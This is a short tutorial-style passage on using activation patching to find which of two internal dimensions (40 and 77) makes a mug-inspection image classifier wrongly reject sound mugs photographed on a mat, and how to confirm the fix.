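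Suppose the photographs suggest that the mat causes the rejections, but the factory can't replace it and has to repair the classifier. Dimensions 40 and 77 both respond to the mat, and the engineers disagree about which to remove. Removing one at a time may change nothing if either is enough to cause a rejection. Instead, they can run the classifier on a photograph of a sound mug on a bare table, replacing the activation of dimension 40 with its value from a photograph of a sound mug on the mat. They can then repeat the test, replacing only dimension 77. If each replacement causes a rejection, they have to remove both dimensions. If only dimension 40 does, removing it should be enough, and dimension 77 can stay for other tasks that need it. Because replacing an activation can create a combination that no photograph produces, they should confirm the repair on new photographs of sound and chipped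 mugs on the mat.
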